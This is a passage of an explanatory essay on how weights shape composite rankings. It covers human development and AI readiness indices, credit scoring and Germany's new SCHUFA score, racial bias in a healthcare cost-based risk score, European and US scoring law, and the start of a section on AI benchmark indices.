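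The widest gap was in the Sustainable Society Index, which covers 151 countries. Its makers gave two of its five headings, "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world", the same weight of 2/7. But holding the first fixed would reduce the variance of the total by about two thirds, compared with less than a tenth for the second. Some headings were negatively correlated, so countries that did well on one tended to do badly on another, and the scores cancelled out.

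Adjusting the weights does not always fix this. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would give every indicator its stated importance, and found them for the Sustainable Society Index. For the 2009 HDI, an index of African governance and the two university rankings, at least one weight would have had to be negative, so a country or university would lose points for doing better on something the makers consider good.

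Paruolo and colleagues treat a mismatch between weight and influence as a flaw in an index, which is fair when the makers present weights as measures of importance. But low influence doesn't always mean that the makers undervalue an indicator. If every country had nearly the same life expectancy, it would hardly affect the ranking, even if everyone thought it mattered most. The dean is also right that, in her formula, a point for publications offsets a point for teaching. The weights set that trade-off rate, but influence also depends on who is being ranked. Readers who see "20%" beside an indicator can't tell from that figure that its influence can differ greatly from its weight.

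Other makers derive the weights from the data. Principal component analysis, for example, can find the weights that spread countries' scores as widely as possible. Such weights are hard to interpret, and the makers of an index of product market regulation replaced the method with a simpler one. Another approach bases weights on how common a problem is, but Decancq and Lugo found that researchers disagree about how to do this. Some give more weight to a hardship that few people suffer, reasoning that it is worse to lack what nearly everyone else has, while others give less weight to a risk that few people face. The same statistics can be used either way, so someone still has to decide whether rarer problems should get more weight or less.

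### Compensation

In a weighted arithmetic mean, a country can make up for weakness in one area with enough strength in another. Suppose one country scores 90 for income and 10 for health, and another scores 48 for both. With equal weights, their averages are 50 and 48, so the first country ranks higher. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product, which is √(90 × 10) = 30 for the first country and √(48 × 48) = 48 for the second, so the second ranks higher.

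The geometric mean still allows compensation, but the trade-off rate depends on a country's scores. For the country with 90 on income and 10 on health, a point of health offsets about nine points of income. For the country with 48 on both, it offsets one. Makers who want no compensation can use the lowest score as the total, which gives the two countries 10 and 48. How much to penalise imbalance is a value judgment. Someone who sees the two scores as parts of one person's life will probably want a heavy penalty, while someone adding up a region's exports may see no reason for one.

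Another advantage of the geometric mean is that dividing an indicator by a constant doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every country's total by the same factor. Decancq and Lugo cite a proof by Ebert and Welsch that, among the averages they consider, only the geometric mean has this property when each indicator gets its own constant. The advantage disappears if the makers also subtract a lowest value, as they do in min-max normalisation. A drawback of the geometric mean is that a country that scores zero on one indicator gets zero overall, whatever its other scores.

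UNDP's own statements on compensation did not match its formula. Its 2005 report said that gains in income or education could not make up for losses in life expectancy. As Decancq and Lugo point out, the HDI was then a weighted mean, in which they could. In 2010 UNDP switched to a geometric mean of the scores for life expectancy, education and income:

HDI = (life × education × income)^(1/3)

It wanted the three to be only imperfect substitutes for each other. When Paruolo and colleagues measured influence in the new version, they found that holding any one of the three fixed would reduce the variance of the total by 84% to 90%, so equal weights did bring nearly equal influence. They found the same balance when they recalculated the index with a plain average. But the new formula had changed the trade-off rates, which a test of influence doesn't measure.

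### The price of a year of life

An index that combines income with life expectancy puts a price on a year of life, whether or not its makers intend to. The price is the extra income that would keep a country's score the same if its life expectancy fell by a year. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, observes that UNDP's reports had never discussed this trade-off explicitly. He had been criticising the HDI on this point since 1997. He found that the price rose from a remarkably low level in poor countries to a very high one in rich countries. Decancq and Lugo report that the formula UNDP used before 2010 valued a year of life at about $7,000 in Belgium and $300 in Côte d'Ivoire.

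In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) calculated that the new formula, though intended as an improvement, greatly reduced the implicit weight on long life in poor countries compared with rich ones. He also found that it valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. He thought most users would not notice this.

Some round figures show how this can happen. Let life expectancy run from 20 to 85 years, and income from $150 to $100,000 a head on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of income counts the same. (The HDI uses such a scale for income.) For a country with income *Y* and life expectancy *L*, the price of a year of life, for small changes, is:

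- with a plain average: *Y* × ln(100,000/150) / (85 − 20), or about 10% of *Y*
- with a geometric mean: *Y* × ln(*Y*/150) / (*L* − 20)

| | Price with a plain average | Price with a geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Poor country ($200 a head, life expectancy 50) | $20 | $2 |
| Rich country ($40,000 a head, life expectancy 80) | $4,000 | $3,700 |

In the poor country, the income gain needed to offset a lost year of life expectancy falls by nine tenths. The country's income score is close to zero, and in a geometric mean a small gain on a very low score raises the total a lot. The country could lose a year of life expectancy and keep its score if incomes grew by 1%. Here, penalising imbalance makes the lives of the worst off count for less against money, even though it sounds like a policy in their favour.

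The HDI's logarithmic scale can be defended in part. It gives a year of life a low dollar value in Côte d'Ivoire, but it also counts $300 there as much as $7,000 in Belgium. These figures can be read as a claim that money matters more to people who have little of it, which few would dispute. That claim explains why a year of life might be worth the same *percentage* of income everywhere, but not why the percentage should fall from 10% to 1% in the poorest countries when the HDI's makers change their averaging method.

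Francisco Rodriguez defended the HDI on behalf of UNDP. According to Ravallion's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Rodriguez claimed that trade-offs were irrelevant to the HDI and that it was "incorrect" even to calculate them, but agreed that the old index was deficient because it assumed constant trade-offs. Ravallion found this puzzling, and it is hard to see how both positions can be right. UNDP may not have meant to put a monetary value on a year of life, but anyone who ranks countries by the HDI accepts the value its formula implies.

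Ravallion had proposed replacing the HDI with one of a family of indices developed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, a later and better defence of the HDI, accepts that these indices have more sensible trade-offs but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. It traces each fault to particular assumptions and shows how to build an index that has neither. This suggests that people who build indices should check both the trade-offs and the rankings. Calling either one sensible is a value judgment, but people can at least discuss whether a year of life should be worth $2.

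### Ready for what?

Indices of countries' progress with AI have the same problems, and their makers agree less about what they are measuring. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) describes nine such indices, three of which show how widely they can differ in what they measure.

Oxford Insights, a consultancy that advises governments, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. Until 2024 the consultancy asked how ready governments were to use AI in public services. For the latest edition, which covers 195 countries in 2025, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) changed the question to "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" They argue that governments also promote AI in the wider economy and protect people from its harms. They call their framework normative because it sets out what governments should be thinking about.

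The International Monetary Fund (IMF) measures how prepared an economy is to adopt AI, and deliberately leaves out who leads in inventing it. Tortoise Media, a British news company, ranked 62 countries on their "AI capacity", with much attention to research and business.

The weights differ as much as the questions. The 2024 Oxford Insights index was a plain average of three headings (government, technology sector, and data and infrastructure), according to UCLA's *Data Critique*. The 2025 edition has six. Its published scores fit weights of 25% each for AI infrastructure and for "development and diffusion", 15% each for governance and for public sector adoption, and 10% each for policy capacity and for resilience. These weights reproduce the order of the top 40 countries. The IMF takes a simple average of four headings, which a World Bank blog lists as digital infrastructure, human capital,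 innovation, and regulation and ethics. Tortoise's weights for 2023, as reported by Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, were:

- research 26%
- commercial ventures 24%
- talent 15%
- development 14%
- infrastructure 11%
- operating environment 6%
- government strategy 4%

In Tortoise's index, one point for research offsets 6.5 points for government strategy, while in the IMF's index a point under any heading offsets a point under any other. With the weights that fit the latest Oxford Insights ranking, one point for AI infrastructure offsets 2.5 points for resilience. Resilience covers how a government manages the social, economic and environmental strains of AI and prepares for new risks to safety and security. A reader who takes "benefit the public" to mean mainly protection from harm would presumably want resilience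 to count for more than infrastructure.

Tortoise also lowered an indicator's weight when many countries had no data for it. This is statistically prudent, but it means that a poorly documented subject counts for less, however important it is. Decancq and Lugo ask why the trade-off between two good things in such schemes should depend on the quality of the data.

China's rank shows how much the question and the weights matter:

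| Index | What it rates | Stated or fitted weights | China's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise 2023 | AI capacity | 4% to 26% | 2nd of 62 |
| Oxford Insights 2024 | government readiness to use AI in public services | equal | 23rd |
| IMF 2023 | preparedness to adopt AI | equal | 31st of 174 |
| Oxford Insights 2025 | government ability to harness AI for the public | 10% to 25% | 8th of 195 |

The IMF rank comes from IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*, an article on an Indian government website. The IMF calls its index indicative and says it should be used to find areas for improvement "rather than being used for ranking purposes".

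The first three rows are close in time, so China's progress can't explain much of the gap between 2nd and 31st. The rise from 23rd to 8th in the Oxford Insights index is harder to interpret. China may have improved, but Oxford Insights also changed the question, the indicators and the weights that year. The scores by heading suggest how the new question affected China's rank. In 2025 China came second to the United States on both AI infrastructure and development and diffusion, which together carry half the fitted weight. On public sector adoption, the heading closest to the old question, it scored 49 out of 100, behind more than 90 countries, including Bangladesh, Uganda and Tanzania.

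That low score may be partly due to a lack of evidence. Iida and colleagues say that outsiders have little access to data on how China uses AI, and that its rank probably understates its abilities. If so, the score depends on how open a government is as well as on what it does.

Combining the same scores differently would also change the ranking. With equal weights for the six headings, Denmark would rise from 11th to 5th and China would fall from 8th to 12th. A geometric mean would give a total of zero to the 18 countries that score zero for policy capacity. Bolivia, which ranks 139th and does moderately well on governance and public sector adoption, would then tie with Eritrea, which ranks 193rd.

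### Re-ranking countries with random weights

Campello and colleagues tested how much the 2023 Tortoise ranking depended on its weights. They first moved one percentage point of weight from operating environment to infrastructure, and Canada and South Korea, in 5th and 6th place, swapped positions.

Campello and colleagues then dropped Tortoise's weights altogether. They drew a random weight between 0 and 1 for each of the seven headings, ranked the countries, and repeated this many times. In the final ranking, they placed one country above another if it had come out ahead in more than half of the draws.

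| Country | Tortoise rank | Rank from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 |
| South Korea | 6 | 4 |
| Israel | 7 | below 10 |
| Germany | 8 | 5 |
| Switzerland | 9 | below 10 |
| Finland | 10 | 8 |

Japan and the Netherlands took 9th and 10th place. Across all 62 countries, the distance between the two rankings was about 0.30, on a measure that is 0 for identical orders and 1 for opposite ones. Tortoise's choice of weights clearly doesn't explain the places of the United States and China, but it partly explains the United Kingdom's 4th place. A British minister who quoted that rank would therefore have been relying on Tortoise's priorities.

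The ranking by Campello and colleagues in effect uses equal weights, although they recommend it for cases where nobody can fairly settle the weights, on the grounds that it does not rely on any fixed set. Every random draw has an equally likely mirror image, in which each weight *w* becomes 1 − *w*. Adding country A's lead over country B in a draw to its lead in the mirror image gives the lead A would have if every weight were 1. So if A is ahead with equal weights, it must be ahead in at least one draw of every mirrored pair, and therefore in at least half of all draws. With enough draws, the random weights reproduce the equal-weight ranking. The exercise also shows how often each result holds, but it still depends on the judgment that research and government strategy deserve the same weight.

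Campello and colleagues were also concerned that Tortoise's headings overlap. Scores for research correlate at 0.86 with those for commercial ventures, 0.85 with development and 0.76 with talent, and research also has the highest weight. They tried an aggregation rule that keeps Tortoise's weights but counts overlapping headings for less. In the milder of two versions, the top ten changed little. Canada and South Korea swapped places, and so did Israel and Germany.

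### When simple weights are good enough

There is a respectable statistical argument that most of this hardly matters. It rests on Dawes's results on equal weights and on a 1976 paper by the statistician Howard Wainer, who argued that forecasters usually lose very little accuracy by replacing carefully fitted weights with equal ones, as long as the indicators are standardised and each points in the right direction. When indicators are strongly correlated, a country that does well on one tends to do well on the others, so most sets of weights produce much the same ranking.

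Dawes's example of X + 2Y and 2X + Y, whose correlation is 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, can be extended to indicators that are correlated. If X and Y are standardised and their correlation is *r*, the correlation between the two totals is:

(4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*)

When *r*, the correlation between two headings, is 0.74, the average for the 2009 HDI, the rankings produced by these opposite weights have a correlation of 0.97, so it makes little difference which weights the makers choose. When *r* is −0.62, the lowest correlation between headings in the Sustainable Society Index, the correlation between the rankings is 0.36, and when *r* is −0.8, it is zero.

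The argument therefore works for the HDI but fails for indices whose components conflict, such as economic output and a clean environment. It is also weak when correlations are positive but low, as in the THES university ranking, where they averaged 0.24. The choice of weights has the most effect when getting more of one good thing means accepting less of another, which is also when people have the most reason to disagree about the weights.

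Even when correlations are high, the argument gives little support for the order of two neighbours in a ranking, as the example of Canada and South Korea showed. Such small differences can matter, because international lending programmes have used composite scores to decide who may borrow. The argument also doesn't justify the rank of a country with very uneven scores, such as China in the Oxford Insights index.

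Correlations can also change within a smaller group. Across 195 countries, rich ones do better on nearly every indicator, and the World Bank blog describes the same pattern in the IMF's index. Among the ten highest-ranked countries in the latest Oxford Insights index, however, AI infrastructure and governance have a correlation of about −0.4. This is partly a result of looking only at the top ten, because a country with a weaker score under one heading needs a stronger one elsewhere to get in. Small changes in the weights can easily reorder these countries, whose exact places make the news.

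## Fitting weights to an outcome: credit scores

Unlike most country indices, credit scores take their weights from the records of past borrowers, so their makers can show that an unpaid bill should lower a score more than a new credit card does. But the makers still have to decide which outcome to predict and which facts about people to use, and lenders have to decide how much risk is too much.

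### How a score is built

A lender starts with people it has already lent to. For each of, say, 100,000 borrowers, it collects the facts it had on the day they applied and notes whether they later went "bad", perhaps by falling 90 days behind within two years. It then fits a logistic regression, a formula that turns those facts into a probability. If *p* is the probability that a borrower goes bad, the odds of repayment are (1 − *p*)/*p*, and the formula is:

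ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

Each *x* is a fact about the borrower and each *b* is its coefficient. A computer finds the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable, and the lender tests the result on borrowers it left out of the fitting.

Logarithms of odds are hard to read, so the lender converts them into points. Suppose it wants 600 points to mean 19-to-1 odds of repayment, which is a default probability of 5%, and wants every 40 points to double the odds. It multiplies each coefficient by 40/ln 2, or about 57.7. If a missed payment in the past year has a coefficient of −1.2, it subtracts 69 points, and if five years at the same address has a coefficient of 0.3, it adds 17. A missed payment therefore offsets four advantages of that size. This is a trade-off rate like the ones in a country index, except that it comes from data.

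But the data have gaps, because a lender knows whether its own borrowers repaid, not whether the people it refused would have. If its staff used to turn away nearly everyone from one district, the lender has little data for fitting the formula to applicants from there. Lenders can estimate the missing outcomes, or observe some of them by approving a few risky applicants at random.

A fitted weight also depends on what else is in the formula. If richer people move house less often and the lender leaves out income, the weight on time at an address will partly reflect income. So that weight doesn't show that staying at one address makes anyone more reliable.

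### What counts as a bad borrower

Ines and Jonas are invented borrowers. Ines, a gardener, pays 40 days late every winter and catches up each spring. Jonas pays on time for 15 months and then never pays again.

| Definition of "bad" | Ines | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days late within 12 months | bad | good |
| 90 days late within 24 months | good | bad |

A score fitted to the first definition will be lower for people with seasonal incomes, while one fitted to the second will mostly be unaffected by their payment patterns. Each can accurately predict its own target variable. Lenders have practical reasons for their choice, since a short period lets them use data from more recent borrowers and a long one captures more defaults. But they are also deciding whether someone who pays late but in full has failed.

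Neither definition covers hardship. German lenders have had to consider it more closely since 20 November 2026, when new rules on consumer credit took effect. According to the Bundestag legal affairs committee's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a lender may now grant an ordinary consumer loan only if the customer is likely to be able to meet the obligations, and it must look at income and spending. A score based only on payment history is not enough to establish that ability.

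### Health costs in place of illness

The best-known case of a badly chosen target variable comes from American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers there use risk scores to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one widely used score at a large teaching hospital, using data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white ones. The developer had fitted the score to patients' medical costs in the following year and left race out of the formula.

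The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. So Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The hospital automatically considered patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme, and at that threshold Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if equally sick patients had been treated alike, the Black share of this top group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

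They also fitted new formulas to the same patients' records, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the formula predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with costs, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the score, to either show that the score did not discriminate or stop using it.

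Cost is a reasonable target for an insurer that wants to know next year's bills. The problem was that hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of who needed help. More accurate predictions of cost would not have corrected this, because the patients really did have low costs.

### Where to draw the line

A lender also needs a cut-off, the score below which it refuses. Suppose it earns a profit *G* of €200 on a loan that the borrower repays and makes a loss *L* of €3,800 on one that goes bad. Its expected profit from an applicant with default probability *p* is:

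(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

This is positive when *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is 200/4,000, or 5%. With these figures, one bad loan loses as much as 19 good ones earn.

If the lender approved 1,000 applicants who each had an 8% probability of default, it could expect to earn €184,000 from the 920 who repaid and lose €304,000 on the other 80. Refusing them all avoids an expected net loss of €120,000 but turns away 920 people who would have repaid.

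The formula attaches no cost to that. If a refusal harms the applicant by an amount *H*, and the lender gives this the same weight as its own money, it should approve when:

*p* < (*G* + *H*)/(*G* + *L*)

With *H* at €200, the limit becomes 400/4,000, or 10%, and all 1,000 applicants get loans. On the points scale above, the cut-off falls from 600 to about 557, although the predictions are the same.

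Counting the applicant's interests can also weigh against lending, because borrowers who default may face debt collectors and years of bad credit. If that harm amounts to *D*, the limit is (*G* + *H*)/(*G* + *L* + *D*). With *D* at €4,000, the limit falls back to 5%. A lender that ignores its applicants' interests could therefore use the same limit as one that considers them carefully.

Lenders can also charge risky borrowers more instead of refusing them. At a default probability of 10%, the lender in this example would break even if it earned about €422 on each good loan. But then the borrowers who repay cover the losses on those who don't, and the higher instalments may push a few more into default.

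### Germany's new SCHUFA score

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, holds data on about 68 million people and receives about 340,000 enquiries a day (Hartmann, 2026, *Schufa*). Banks use its score when they consider a loan, and phone companies use it when they sign up a customer. Until this year, SCHUFA supplied six scores for different industries, along with a "base score" for consumers that didn't match any of them. These scores drew on about 250 pieces of data (Huertas, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*).

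On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a single score with twelve criteria and a scale from 100 to 999. Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, sets out how it awards the points:

| Criterion | Points | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment disruptions | 100–264 | recently settled | none |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | under 3 months | 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | under 6 months | 15 years or more |
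| Time at current address | 0–94 | up to 7 months | 20 years or more |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | under a year | over 2 years, or no credit line |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past year | 0–117 | three or more | none |
| Enquiries from outside banking in the past year | 0–99 | four or more | none or one |
| Instalment loans taken out in the past year | 0–66 | three or more | none |
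| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | over 6 years | up to 3 years, or no loan |
| Record on instalment loans | 0–19 | still open, or ended badly | repaid properly |
| Mortgage or guarantee | 0–55 | neither | either |
| Identity check | 0–38 | not done | done |

A "payment disruption" is typically a bill that someone has neither disputed nor paid after two written reminders. SCHUFA gives no score to anyone with an unsettled payment disruption. Once the person settles it, they get 100 points, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two.

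SCHUFA calls this the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks. It says it replaced the old scores, which dated from 2016, because people now take out more small loans and use comparison sites, and because they want control over their data. Companies and consumers now see the same number, and anyone can add up their own points. SCHUFA also gives reasons for individual criteria. For example, it says a credit card shows that the bank trusts the customer, but argues that only time will show whether the customer uses it responsibly.

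This is far more than most raters publish, and it lets people work out SCHUFA's trade-off rates. Someone who settled a payment disruption two years ago is 112 points short of the maximum for that criterion. Someone who leaves an address after 20 years loses 94 points. Three applications for bank accounts or credit cards in a year lower the score by 117 points. All else being equal, a person who makes three applications in a year to find a better bank scores slightly lower than one who ignored two payment reminders and settled the debt two years ago.

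That may be statistically correct, but nobody can check it from the table, because the table gives points without default rates and doesn't define the outcome the points are meant to predict. It also has no cut-offs, since each bank or shop sets its own.

Businesses are switching to the new score gradually. About a quarter of SCHUFA's business customers used it at first, and Jäger reports that SCHUFA expected half to do so by the end of 2026. Banks need their supervisor's approval to switch, and Huertas notes that the old scores will remain available until the end of 2028. A consumer who knows their new score may therefore still face a decision based on an old one. Companies can also ask SCHUFA for additional credit data. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), this led critics to question SCHUFA's claim to transparency in September,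 and SCHUFA defended the claim.

### Complaints about moving, switching and never borrowing

The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) collected complaints that people brought to its advice centres between March and May 2026. In vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (18 June 2026), several people object that they lose points for sensible or ordinary behaviour. One regularly compares providers and loses points for switching. Another asks, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" A third sees no reason why people who never needed a credit card should score lower than those who have had one for years. A man with more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts was upset by his score of 695.

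Advisers picked out striking cases for the report, and vzbv warns that these don't show how common such problems are. According to Huertas, SCHUFA says that 83% of consumers stayed in the same score class after the changeover, 9% moved up and 8% moved down, mostly from "excellent" to "good". If that holds for all 68 million people, more than five million moved down. The figures don't show how many of them had recently moved house or switched banks.

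The complaint about never borrowing is partly right. Someone who has never had an instalment loan, a mortgage or a guarantee gets 9 of the 19 points for their loan record and none of the 55 for a mortgage, so they can't score more than 934. But they also get all 163 points available on three other criteria, because they have no recent or long-running loans. As for the man with €300,000, savings are not among the twelve criteria, and SCHUFA never claimed to measure his wealth. It may still have predicted his behaviour badly.

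SCHUFA replies that it counts several bank enquiries within 28 days as one, so comparing offers over a few weeks should do little harm. It says it is also working on a problem vzbv raises about closed accounts. Data protection rules can stop an agency from using a contract after it ends, so a customer who switches banks after many years may lose the benefit of that history.

Young people find it harder to get a high score because people normally can't take on credit before they are 18. Hardly anyone under 38 can get full marks for their oldest bank contract, and hardly anyone under 33 for their oldest credit card. SCHUFA answers that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "excellent" score, and that the new score can improve quickly. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* reports that a consumer advice centre also thought the charge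 of unfairness to the young was only partly true. The two-thirds figure would be more informative alongside the share for 50-year-olds and the default rates of both groups. If young people with a score of 700 miss fewer payments than older people with the same score, SCHUFA is underrating them. If they miss the same number, the score is accurate about them, and the remaining dispute is about fairness.

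### Whether prediction is enough

There is a serious argument for using anything that predicts default. A lender that can't tell risky applicants from safe ones will charge everybody more or lend to fewer people. Careful borrowers then pay for careless ones, and some people get loans that ruin them. On this view, a criterion doesn't have to seem relevant as long as it predicts default.

Suppose that 4% of people who have just moved house default, compared with 2% of people who haven't. Moving then helps predict default, but the 96% of movers who repay lose points too. Every statistical score penalizes some people for what similar people did. People who miss a payment at least lose points for how they handled a debt, while a nurse who moves to another city for a job loses them for something unrelated to debt. Whether a credit score should take that difference into account is a value judgment.

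Some criteria also change how people behave. vzbv reports that people feel pressured to stay with a provider to protect their score. If many people stay, banks have less reason to offer good terms, and customers in general are worse off. Predictive accuracy doesn't measure this effect.

SCHUFA relies on more than prediction. Huertas lists its four guiding principles as explainability, transparency, fairness and "influenceability", meaning that people should be able to affect their score. Time at an address does poorly on influenceability, because the only way to earn the points is to live there for 20 years.

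The makers of a score could show how much a disputed criterion improves its accuracy by refitting the formula without it. A common measure of accuracy is the Gini coefficient, which is based on how often the score ranks a randomly chosen borrower who didn't default above a randomly chosen one who did. If it does so 80% of the time, the Gini coefficient is 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. If dropping time at an address lowered the coefficient from 0.60 to 0.59, the score would put one more pair in 200 in the wrong order, and people could argue about whether to accept that loss of accuracy so that others could move without hurting their scores.

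Dropping a criterion may well reduce accuracy only a little. SCHUFA says its predictions remained highly accurate after it went from about 250 pieces of data to twelve criteria. The twelve are presumably among the most useful, so dropping one of them could reduce accuracy more than dropping the others did. Still, the change makes it harder to argue that any particular criterion is indispensable.

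### What the courts require

The lawyer Hubrig (2026) recalls in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* that when a bank refused applicants credit, it would blame SCHUFA's score, and SCHUFA would say that the bank had made the decision. EU data protection law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect them. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in case C-634/21 that calculating a score is itself such a decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it, so SCHUFA could no longer say that it merely supplied information.

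An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but Dun & Bradstreet could explain how far different data would have changed the result. Trade secrets are not automatically exempt. If the company claims that information is a trade secret, it must show it to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

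In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four complaints about SCHUFA's old scores. In one, described in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), a man had received a letter with a table of the scores that SCHUFA had sent to companies over the previous year. For enquiries from the same bank, his stated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why. A court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted his data, but the federal court overturned the Dresden rulings and sent all four cases back (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026).

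Under the new ruling, people can demand a detailed explanation only once a score has had a noticeable effect on a contract. In return, the court made that effect easier to prove. If a refusal follows soon after SCHUFA sends a score, courts will presume that the score caused it. Hubrig welcomes this presumption but objects that a right to information has become a way to limit damage after the fact. People who never apply because they expect a refusal seem to miss out, since they have no rejected contract to point to.

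### What German law now bans

A new section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026. It allows companies to base automated decisions about contracts on scores, under certain conditions. In the final text, which the Bundestag committee recommended in April, scores may not use:

- data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and other specially protected matters
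- age, sex or name
- personal data from the use of social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
- address data.

Companies may not score children under 18. The data they use must be demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a recognised statistical method, but the banned data stay banned even if they predict well. The committee's reasons for the bans are openly about values. It considers that age, sex, names and addresses carry a risk of discrimination, and that bank transactions reveal too much about how people live.

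The ban on addresses closes a loophole in the previous law, which let companies use address data as long as a score wasn't based on them alone. SCHUFA says it doesn't use age, sex, origin or name, but vzbv's *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* described German credit agencies in general as using addresses, age and sex.

It is less clear whether SCHUFA can still use its criterion for time at an address, which is worth up to 94 points. The length of a stay doesn't reveal whether a street is rich or poor, which was the main worry. But an agency needs address records to calculate it, and the committee says that using address data for a score is now impermissible without exception. The committee doesn't mention length of residence in its reasons. The ban on using a person's age doesn't stop a company from using the age of their credit card, though the two are bound to be related.

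Anyone can ask a company that produces such a score for the data and criteria it used, the weights of the most influential ones, how informative the score is and who received it. The committee suggests that the company give a Gini coefficient and compare the person's score with other people's. Unlike the federal court, the section doesn't require a refusal before someone can ask. People can also contest a decision and have a human make it. But the section doesn't require companies to justify a cut-off or say what they would have counted as a default.

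Industry told the government that it already answers most such requests and that the main change is having to keep the information for a year. The governing CDU/CSU argued that the rules would give companies, especially banks, more legal certainty. Online shops can still use the automated address checks they rely on against fraud, because the section doesn't cover them.

Section 37a leaves intact an exception in EU law for people who explicitly consent to an automated decision. The far-right AfD argued that if the ban makes scores less informative, applicants will consent to the use of more data to get better terms. EU law requires consent to be free, but it is hard to feel free to refuse when refusing means a more expensive loan. The party also argued that accurate scores protect people from loans they can't afford. The Greens welcomed section 37a but voted against the whole bill because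 of other provisions.

On 26 November, Germany's data protection authorities said in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) that the section applies directly only to automated decisions. If a bank clerk really decides, with the score as one consideration, the bans don't apply directly, but the authorities say companies should still consider the reasons for the bans when weighing their own interests against the customer's. People can still argue about how much a clerk has to do before a decision counts as human.

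### Disparate impact in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. But its rules let lenders use age in a statistically sound credit score, provided that it doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. Lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles people to learn the main factors that lowered their credit score. Job applicants have also invoked this act against hiring scores.

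For decades, US regulators also looked at results. Under the disparate-impact test, a neutral criterion can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender can defend the criterion by showing a legitimate business need, but even a criterion that predicts default can fail the test if another method would meet that need with less harm.

The federal government has turned against this test. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise enforcing it. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the 1974 act, proposed amending them to state that the act does not allow disparate-impact claims. It is still illegal to discriminate deliberately, including by using a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact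 claims.

Some states enforce the test themselves. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a case brought by the Massachusetts attorney general. She alleged that its automated model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly because it used the average default rate at each applicant's college. That rate may well help predict who repays, but a lender that uses it penalizes some applicants because other people from their college defaulted.

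## Averaging benchmark results into one score for an AI model

Firms that rate AI models choose the weight of each benchmark themselves, as the makers of country indices do. A lender can check a credit score against missed payments, but there is no comparable record of a model's intelligence to fit the weights to.

The Intelligence Index, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, is a widely quoted rating. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first at 58 points out of 100. In November Claude Fable 5.2 led 74 models with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The company concedes that the index has limitations and may not suit every use, but is confident that it is "more useful" for comparing language models "than any other metric in existence today". That is a mixed claim, because how useful a comparison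 is depends on what someone wants a model for.

### Nine benchmarks and their weights

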